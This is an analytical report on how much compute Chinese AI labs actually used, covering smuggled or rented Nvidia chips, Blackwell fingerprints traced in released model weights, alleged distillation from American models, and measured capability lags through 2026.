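The best-documented holding is High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s, which dates from before the controls. An A100 does 16-bit arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster had more raw computing power than the one that trained V3.

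Alexandr Wang made the best-known claim about hidden chips in January 2025. He told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which he said the company could not discuss because of the export controls. He offered no evidence, and Scale AI, the company he ran at the time, supplied training data to DeepSeek's American competitors.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published a more detailed estimate about a week later. It also estimated roughly 50,000 chips, but of several Hopper types: about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and H20s for the rest. Because the H20 is so slow, this mix has about half the computing power that Wang described, so it doesn't confirm his number, though some people cite it as confirmation. The firm also believed that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading.

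In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Its unnamed sources said the chips had been smuggled into China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives The Information's figure as about 2,000 chips, while other accounts give it as several thousand. An American official also said that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

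The next table converts these claims into H100s by the speed of 16-bit arithmetic.

| | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with V3's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 | 1 |
| High-Flyer's early cluster | 10,000 A100s | 3,200 | 1.5 times |
| Wang | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 24 times |
| SemiAnalysis | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s | 24,500 | 12 times |
| The Information | about 2,000 Blackwells | 4,500 | 2.2 times |

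SemiAnalysis's estimate is more careful than Wang's, but it is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek's engineers wrote, which was that regulation had limited their deployment to just over two thousand chips. The engineers may have meant only one cluster, or the other chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate may have arrived later.

The accounts of other companies provide another rough check. Final training runs made up between 10 and 23 percent of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's run made up a similar share at DeepSeek, the company's R&D that year took 12 to 29 million chip-hours, which 1,400 to 3,300 H800s could supply. The chips SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek could supply about 215 million chip-hours, and V3's run would be 1.3 percent of that. Either DeepSeek ran far more experiments for each final run than those companies did, or it used most of the chips for something else,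 or it had fewer chips than SemiAnalysis estimated.

These possibilities imply very different values of σ. If DeepSeek used 20,000 fast chips for experiments, it was a well-equipped laboratory, even though it trained a cheap model. The published evidence does not show which possibility is correct, so an estimate of σ based on DeepSeek's experiment compute justifies at most one significant figure and may not be worth quoting at all.

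### Traces of the chips in published weights

Until November 2026, the claims about Blackwells rested on unnamed sources and officials. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit research group, then published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He found it in the weights, or parameters, of Chinese models, which the laboratories release publicly.

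Before training begins, software fills the weights with random-looking values, which a generator calculates from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same values, but where each value goes in the weights depends on the chip.

A chip divides the work among many parallel threads. In DePue's simplified example, which Kasanmascheff relays, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the first thread produces the same values, but they land in positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers both the seed and the spacing therefore learns how many threads the chip used.

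The number of threads depends on the chip's processor cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, each core runs 2,048 threads when the set of weights is large. Multiplying gives the spacing:

| Chips | Processor cores | Spacing between one thread's values |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
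| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some intact. A language model has a row of weights for every word or symbol in its vocabulary, and the rows for symbols that never appear in the training text can stay unchanged. Other weights keep a weak statistical resemblance to their starting values. *SeedPrints*, a paper on identifying the seeds behind language models, also found this resemblance.

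DePue compared about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout with the published weights. With that many attempts, some will look similar by chance. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest match for each suspect model was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, which chance does not plausibly explain. DePue also confirmed the settings on weights he had kept out of the search.

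DePue then tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. DeepSeek had used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, which made the two models easier to compare. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that he tested in V3, and a B300 could not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the work. In V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows were highly correlated with the B300's values, and training had partly altered the remaining 8. The H100 matched none of the 469. DePue also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI.

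In all, six models from four companies match Blackwell chips:

| Company | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Blackwell group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200/B300 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200/GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200/GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200/B300 |
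| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200/GB300 |

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. This result supports the method but is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. The exact matches on physical chips are stronger evidence for V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

Only one other type of chip, AMD's MI300X, is known to produce the same layouts. DePue got it to produce Blackwell's layouts by switching off all but 148 or 152 of its 304 processor cores. He ruled out the MI300X for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. Kasanmascheff reports that of the 377 surviving values on which the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. AMD remains possible for the other five models, but a laboratory would have had to switch off cores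 on its own chips in the same unusual way. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so using it instead of a Blackwell would make little difference to the question of access.

Outside checks have been limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them. According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code came with data for only five sets of weights and left out V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips.

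### From starting values to a training run

The method identifies the chip that created a model's starting values, but the laboratory could have trained the model on a different machine or reused the values from an older model. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and is probably the same model with further training, so the six models may come from only five large runs.

Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code go back to the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. DePue found no trace at all in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

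The 24 checks make it more likely that DeepSeek also used the Blackwells for training. In those checks, the starting values pointed to the same chips the developers had disclosed training on, so laboratories evidently tend to generate the starting values and train on the same hardware. But developers who disclose their hardware may have simpler arrangements than those who combine chips from several places. V4's software runs on Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that DeepSeek has been widely reported to train on Huawei's chips without disclosing it. The starting values would look the same if a run began on Blackwells and continued partly on other hardware.

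Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, examined the 4,000 most popular ones in May 2026 and found that developers seldom disclose their training hardware. DeepSeek's silence on the subject is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Unemployment Labs also estimates how many chips each run would have needed:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × 0.35 × length of the run in seconds)

The factor of 0.35 assumes that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. The formula works well for V3. At 35% of the H800's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 2,048 chips would take 54 days to perform V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek reported just under two months. For the newer models, the length of the run is also a guess, usually two to three months, and the ranges are wide.

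| Blackwells needed for | At least | Best estimate | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars, at about $70,000 per installed chip. The Vanguard notes that the researchers are not confident in the chip counts.

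These numbers cannot reveal whether a laboratory used more operations than it declared, because the formula starts from the operations implied by each model's size and training data. V4-Pro's pretraining took the same number of operations whether Blackwells, Hoppers or Huawei chips performed them. Discovering that a laboratory used Blackwells therefore doesn't affect an efficiency advantage measured in operations, but it does invalidate one measured in chip-hours, because a Blackwell does more than twice as much work per hour as an H800.

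The discovery matters more for total compute. A laboratory that could get a thousand or more Blackwells for a final run could probably also use them for experiments before and after it. DePue thinks the companies' total spending on restricted chips is likely in the billions of dollars, but this is a guess because his evidence covers only the models they released.

### Access and legality

It is impossible to tell from a model's weights where the chips that trained it were or who owned them. The company could have smuggled Blackwells into China, bought them through a foreign subsidiary, or rented them in another country.

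Moonshot may have obtained chips in more than one of these ways. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that it had acquired servers with GB300s and also used GB300s in Thailand (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The weights of Kimi K3 are consistent with his allegation, though they match a GB200 as well as a GB300.

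The legal position was unclear for much of this period. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that in June 2026 American officials feared Chinese companies had used a gap in the rules to obtain Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries. A few days before the November 2026 rule, Tom's Hardware wrote that, as far as it could tell, renting Blackwells abroad was not illegal, but BIS disagrees about large-scale supply.

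MiniMax is probably the most innocent case. It rents its training clusters, so it could have trained M3 on B200s without owning any. Its accounts include the rental payments, so the comparison with Anthropic's spending holds whichever chips it rented.

At least some Blackwells reached China itself. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, reported in late November that racks of them had turned up in a Chinese data center. No public evidence links those racks to any of the six models.

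A match with Hopper does not prove compliance either, because the H800 leaves the same trace as the H100, which needed a license from the start. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. These companies are better cases than DeepSeek or Moonshot for studying how laboratories manage without the latest chips, but it is still unknown how many older chips they had or how they got them.

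V3 and R1, the models that started the debate, also match Hopper, consistent with what DeepSeek said. The Blackwell evidence therefore does not discredit the claims DeepSeek made in 2024 and early 2025, but it does make V4 and Kimi K3 weaker examples of what engineers can do without advanced American chips.

An hour on a smuggled chip counts the same as an hour on a lawful one when estimating σ. But black-market prices are one of the few ways to observe the shadow price of compute, because a laboratory that pays a smuggler more than the ordinary price values an extra chip at no less than what it paid.

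### Rented and smuggled compute across China

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their AI compute abroad and get about a fifth from smuggled chips. Hutong Research, a consultancy that covers China, puts the overseas share at about 30 percent. The two estimates of overseas compute are fairly close. Overseas compute is much easier to measure than smuggling because it leaves traces such as building projects and import records.

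If the Institute for Progress is right, lawful chips inside China provide about 55 percent of Chinese compute. The true total would be 1.8 times that amount, so an apparent tenfold gap between an American laboratory and a typical Chinese one would really be about 5.5-fold.

Overseas compute also changes the national comparison. In public data on AI supercomputers, the United States had five times as much computing power as China, counted by where the machines were located. If Chinese companies had 30 percent of their computing power abroad, counting it would lower the ratio to about 3.5. That figure is too low, because it leaves out the data centers American companies use abroad.

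In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz of Epoch AI looked for smuggling in customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 46,000 Blackwells at $70,000 each, enough for around twenty clusters of the size V4-Pro needed. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods in transit or differences in classification. Older chips would also have cost less, so the same money would have bought more of them.

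Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, attributes to Epoch AI a far larger figure of about two million advanced chips that entered China in those two years through schemes to hide their destination. Even at $20,000 each, they would be worth $40 billion, more than twelve times the gap in the Malaysian records. If both numbers are right, most of the smuggled chips took other routes. The Epoch AI figure is also hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's estimate, since two million smuggled chips would be a fifth of the total only if China had access to about ten million.

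Legal imports to Malaysia give a firmer sense of scale. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that the country imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, though not all were for Chinese customers. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips there were for ByteDance. That installation has more than ten times as many chips as DePue's best estimate for any of the five training runs.

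National shares are therefore a poor guide to any single laboratory's compute. ByteDance could afford a data center abroad, but a startup with $100 million could not. Multiplying every Chinese laboratory's declared compute by 1.8 would correct too little for some companies and too much for others, and would still not show which had achieved more with less compute.

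## Distillation and ideas copied from frontier laboratories

A laboratory can also benefit from chips it has never bought or rented, by training its model on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories do this on a huge scale.

In the strict sense, distillation trains a "student" model to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces this sum at each position in the text:

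−Σ p(v) log q(v)

A paying customer of an AI company usually sees only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. The customer can train a student on that text by reducing −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher produced. If the teacher samples its tokens from p, this loss equals the sum above on average. The text is a noisier signal than the probabilities, so the student needs more training data. In debates about China, "distillation" nearly always means training on a teacher's text.

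Generating a teacher model's text takes far less compute than training the teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's count. At two operations per active parameter for each token, generating them took about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in V3's final training run. A student trained on them benefits from that run and from the experiments before it, but its developer declares only the compute used to train the student.

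Distillation therefore gives laboratories under export controls some of the benefit of their competitors' chips, which makes σ look higher than it is. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of its rival's experiment compute, the same staff, and a true σ of 0.5. In the CES function with equal weights, it produces 0.18 of the rival's research output. If it also borrows findings worth a quarter of the rival's output, its total is 0.43, about what it would have produced alone with a σ of 2. Outsiders who overlooked the borrowing would conclude that staff can easily replace chips.

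### The dispute over R1

Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check the claim because DeepSeek has not published R1's training data.

DeepSeek told the referees reviewing its R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. As reported, the denial covers only reasoning examples, so DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's outputs in other parts of the training.

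Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggest DeepSeek's method is good enough without OpenAI's examples.

The technical evidence also favors DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that OpenAI's o1 hid its reasoning steps from users. That would have made its reasoning much harder to copy than its answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports that R1-Zero, trained without worked examples, scored 75.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The finished R1, which did train on examples, scored 71.5 percent. Copied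 examples are therefore unlikely to be the main source of R1's reasoning, although the base model may have learned something from AI-written text on the web.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 the accusations became much more specific. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave larger numbers and named more companies.

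| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May–July 2026) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July 2026) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |

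These figures all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, but it has not published the underlying records. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so they do not show which company collected the most.

Anthropic also says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, MiniMax was collecting training data systematically, and ordinary use by its engineers would not explain the traffic.

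The US government has made similar accusations. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their advisory also lists the models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory adds some weight to the claims, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same American AI companies.

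China's embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander," PC Gamer reported. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The least well-supported claim, which that article attributes to unnamed sources, is that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1-Pro and an upgraded V4.1-Flash. Nobody has published logs or training data to support it.

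The best public evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. In an example from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice exists, but the university's project was thousands of times smaller than the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

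Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Much of the alleged copying happened too late to explain the models that started the debate. Anthropic's large figure for DeepSeek is from July 2026, a year and a half after R1 and three months after V4. Distillation is a bigger problem for estimates of σ that use the Chinese models of 2026.

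### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's analysis starts with DeepSeek's experiment, which used R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. Epoch AI says the students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek reports in its paper that it trained them on about 800,000 written examples. Any laboratory with access to R1's text could train models the same way.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond |
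|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent of its score on AIME. The smallest also scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four possible answers.

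According to Epoch AI, distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. The gap suggests that the saving depends heavily on which skills the training examples cover. A laboratory could use distillation to match a frontier model on mathematics and still be far behind on other tasks.

Epoch AI therefore also looked for models that did well across many tasks. Olmo 3, the open model, needed a sixth as many training tokens as its competitors, so distillation cut the tokens it needed by at most about sixfold. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, though mini models often do worse at recalling facts. It is unclear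 how much compute these reductions in tokens and parameters save.

Based on this evidence, Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. It calls this a weak guess.

Distillation does not require much data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, suggests that an exchange with Claude contains roughly 10,000 tokens. On that assumption, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Lambert thinks that this much data could meaningfully improve post-training. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $1.5 million, or about 1 percent of MiniMax's annual spending on R&D compute.

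At the average length Lambert suggests, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion, far more than the government's "billions of tokens" for six companies. Either the average exchange was much shorter or the agencies counted only part of the traffic. The laboratories may not have trained on all of the exchanges. Anthropic says that Z.ai also used Claude to clean data and grade answers, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their customers' requests.

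If distillation accounted for a factor of three to five, a laboratory's apparent tenfold efficiency advantage would shrink to between 2 and 3.3. Also removing half a year of ordinary progress, at a rate of threefold a year, would leave between 1.2 and 1.9. The distillation correction would be too large for R1, which probably owed little to distillation from OpenAI. If the rate of ordinary progress was estimated from laboratories that were catching up, the two corrections would also count some of distillation's effect twice, because those laboratories use distillation too.

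### Why a student still needs reinforcement learning

Distillation is unlikely to explain all of a model's reasoning ability. Lambert argues that reasoning well on many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A teacher model's examples mostly show good solutions, so they rarely cover the situation a student model is in after making a mistake halfway through a problem. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, so it can learn to notice and correct such mistakes.

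The AIME scores in Guo and colleagues show how much worked examples and reinforcement learning can each contribute. V3's base model scored 15.6 percent. An early version of R1, trained on a few thousand worked examples, scored 59.0 percent, and reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0. After further training of both kinds, the finished R1 reached 79.8 percent. The worked examples produced a large improvement, but R1 needed reinforcement learning to get close to o1.

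A laboratory that distills therefore still needs chips, as well as engineers to build the tasks and automatic checks for reinforcement learning. A stronger model can also help with that work. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. If so, Claude replaced some of the laboratories' labor as well as some of their compute, and counting only their staff and chips understates what went into the research.

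Anthropic argues that people are wrong to take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that innovation can overcome export controls, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. A several-fold saving in compute from distillation would support that argument for a laboratory that distilled heavily. But Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much any particular Chinese model gained from distillation.

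Laboratories can distill only from models they can access. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### Copied ideas

A laboratory can also avoid some experiments by learning what worked for a competitor, without using the competitor's outputs. When OpenAI announced o1, other laboratories learned that a language model could be trained to reason at length and that the results justified the chips used, which OpenAI had not known when it took the risk. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic was able to build its own version within about two weeks of the announcement.

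Epoch AI's best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew its general design but not the details of its training built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The general design was enough to produce a good system, though a less accurate one. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, and it used roughly half as much compute (1.4 × 10^21 operations, against 3 × 10^21).

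Published methods can spare a laboratory even more work. DeepSeek built on other people's papers for mixture of experts and the Muon optimizer, so its own experiment compute does not include the compute others used to discover them. American laboratories can read the same papers, however, so published methods alone do not explain why a Chinese laboratory would need less compute.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. The production function counts a new employee as one unit of labor, even if a former employer used thousands of chip-hours to learn what that person knows. This would make labor look like a better substitute for compute than it is. But pay draws researchers mostly toward the American laboratories. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.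 About a quarter of the DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution traced had been affiliated with an American institution, most of them for just one year. Former staff of American laboratories were therefore probably not a major source of DeepSeek's methods.

Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold compute gap. It cites a study of firms working on similar technology, which found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms raise their research spending by 10 percent. If that relationship held far beyond the small changes it describes, a tenfold increase in other firms' research spending would multiply a company's market value by 1.6 to 2. Market value is a poor proxy for research output, so this is only weak evidence that the effect is moderate.

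Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still have to train a model with it. That might take three months, during which the frontier laboratories would keep improving their own models.

### Ideas that reach American laboratories

Chinese laboratories also contribute ideas to American ones. DeepSeek published R1's methods in detail, and by September 2025 Sun thought that almost all reinforcement learning research on language models that year might have drawn on them in some way. American companies disclose much less about their training, so outsiders cannot tell how many of DeepSeek's techniques they have adopted. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on outputs from DeepSeek's models, but it offers no evidence.

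When American laboratories adopt DeepSeek's techniques, the measured difference between Chinese and American laboratories narrows. Suppose DeepSeek discovers and publishes a method that halves the compute a model needs, and OpenAI uses it in its next model. A comparison of the two companies' next models would show no advantage for DeepSeek from the method, and would therefore understate the skill of its researchers.

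This bias is opposite to the one from distillation, but the two may not cancel out. R1's methods cannot have affected the comparison between R1 and o1, because OpenAI released o1 first. The effect could be larger in comparisons of later models. American laboratories probably gain more from reading Chinese papers than Chinese laboratories gain from reading American ones, because the leading American companies now publish little. Model outputs, as far as is known, flow mostly from American companies to Chinese ones.

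### Whether spending patterns reveal copying

Copying lets a follower skip experiments. Denain and Wu suggest this could explain why final training runs take up a larger share of R&D compute at MiniMax than at OpenAI. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's.

When Denain and Wu published their analysis in March 2026, Anthropic had accused MiniMax of distillation but not Z.ai, which seemed to match the difference in the two companies' spending. The only sign of copying at Z.ai was that its GLM-5 model often identified itself as Claude, and Denain and Wu gave this little weight because AI-written text on the web could have the same effect. Anthropic's later allegations against Z.ai make the contrast less convincing. But those allegations concern the summer of 2026, and the spending figures for Z.ai end in June 2025, so the allegations do not show that Z.ai was copying during the period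 the figures cover.

The share could also stay the same even if a laboratory copied a great deal. Suppose a company spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on final runs, so final runs account for 10 percent of the total. If copied ideas halve its spending on experiments, that share rises to 18 percent. If distillation also halves its spending on final runs, the share falls back to 10 percent, and the company gets the same result for half the money.

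With only three companies, no statistical method could separate copying from the other explanations. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai differ in size, products and distance from the frontier, and their figures cover different periods. Denain and Wu hope for more data when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX sell shares to the public, but that would mainly add evidence about American laboratories. Isolating the effect of copying would require data from more laboratories behind the frontier, preferably including some that had little access to frontier models.

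Blocking distillation could provide more direct evidence, because laboratories that depended on it should fall further behind. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But unnamed sources cited by International Business Times UK say that Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI in response. The United States also restricted foreign chip rentals in November 2026. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen described the two measures together as a short-term "total lockdown" in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the laboratories lacked chips or the outputs of American models.

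## Delays, Huawei chips and the capability gap since 2025

If skilled staff can easily replace compute, Chinese models should keep pace with American ones even as the compute gap grows. Otherwise, the capability lag should widen. This lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a follower matching it.

Even if Chinese and American methods are equally good, a tenfold gap in training compute produces a lag of about eight months. The estimates based on the two Llama families give five and eleven months. Each further doubling of the gap adds about two and a half months. A four-month lag at a tenfold gap would mean that American methods need about 3.4 times as much compute as Chinese methods, and distillation alone could plausibly account for that difference.

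The gap in training compute has been fairly stable. R1 used about a tenth of o1's compute. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, one-eleventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5 in Epoch AI's data. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that the gap in total compute had also changed little, and that this was why Chinese models had not fallen further behind.

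Company budgets suggest a slowly growing gap. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and MiniMax's spending on R&D compute about 2.5-fold, so the ratio between them grows about 1.6-fold a year. If both companies' methods were equally good, that would lengthen the lag by less than two months a year. A steady lag up to late 2026 is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### The measured lags

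Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 run from three months to ten.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Open models with the best closed ones | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index | Open models with the best closed ones | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index | Chinese models with American ones | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
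| US government tests | V4-Pro with American models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK government tests | Chinese open models with closed ones | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Open models with closed ones | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek's V4 report | V4 with the best models | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI first estimated that open models were three months behind the best closed ones on this index, and later, using data from 2026, four months behind. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The averages for open and Chinese models don't conflict, because they cover different periods and the open group includes American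 models such as Meta's Llama.

The rise from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. Epoch AI has also revised the index between editions. It once described the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as about seven points, but in the 2026 edition the gap is 2.7 points.

The scores in that edition allow a rough check on individual Chinese models. The lag below is the time since the first American model with at least the same score.

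| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months |

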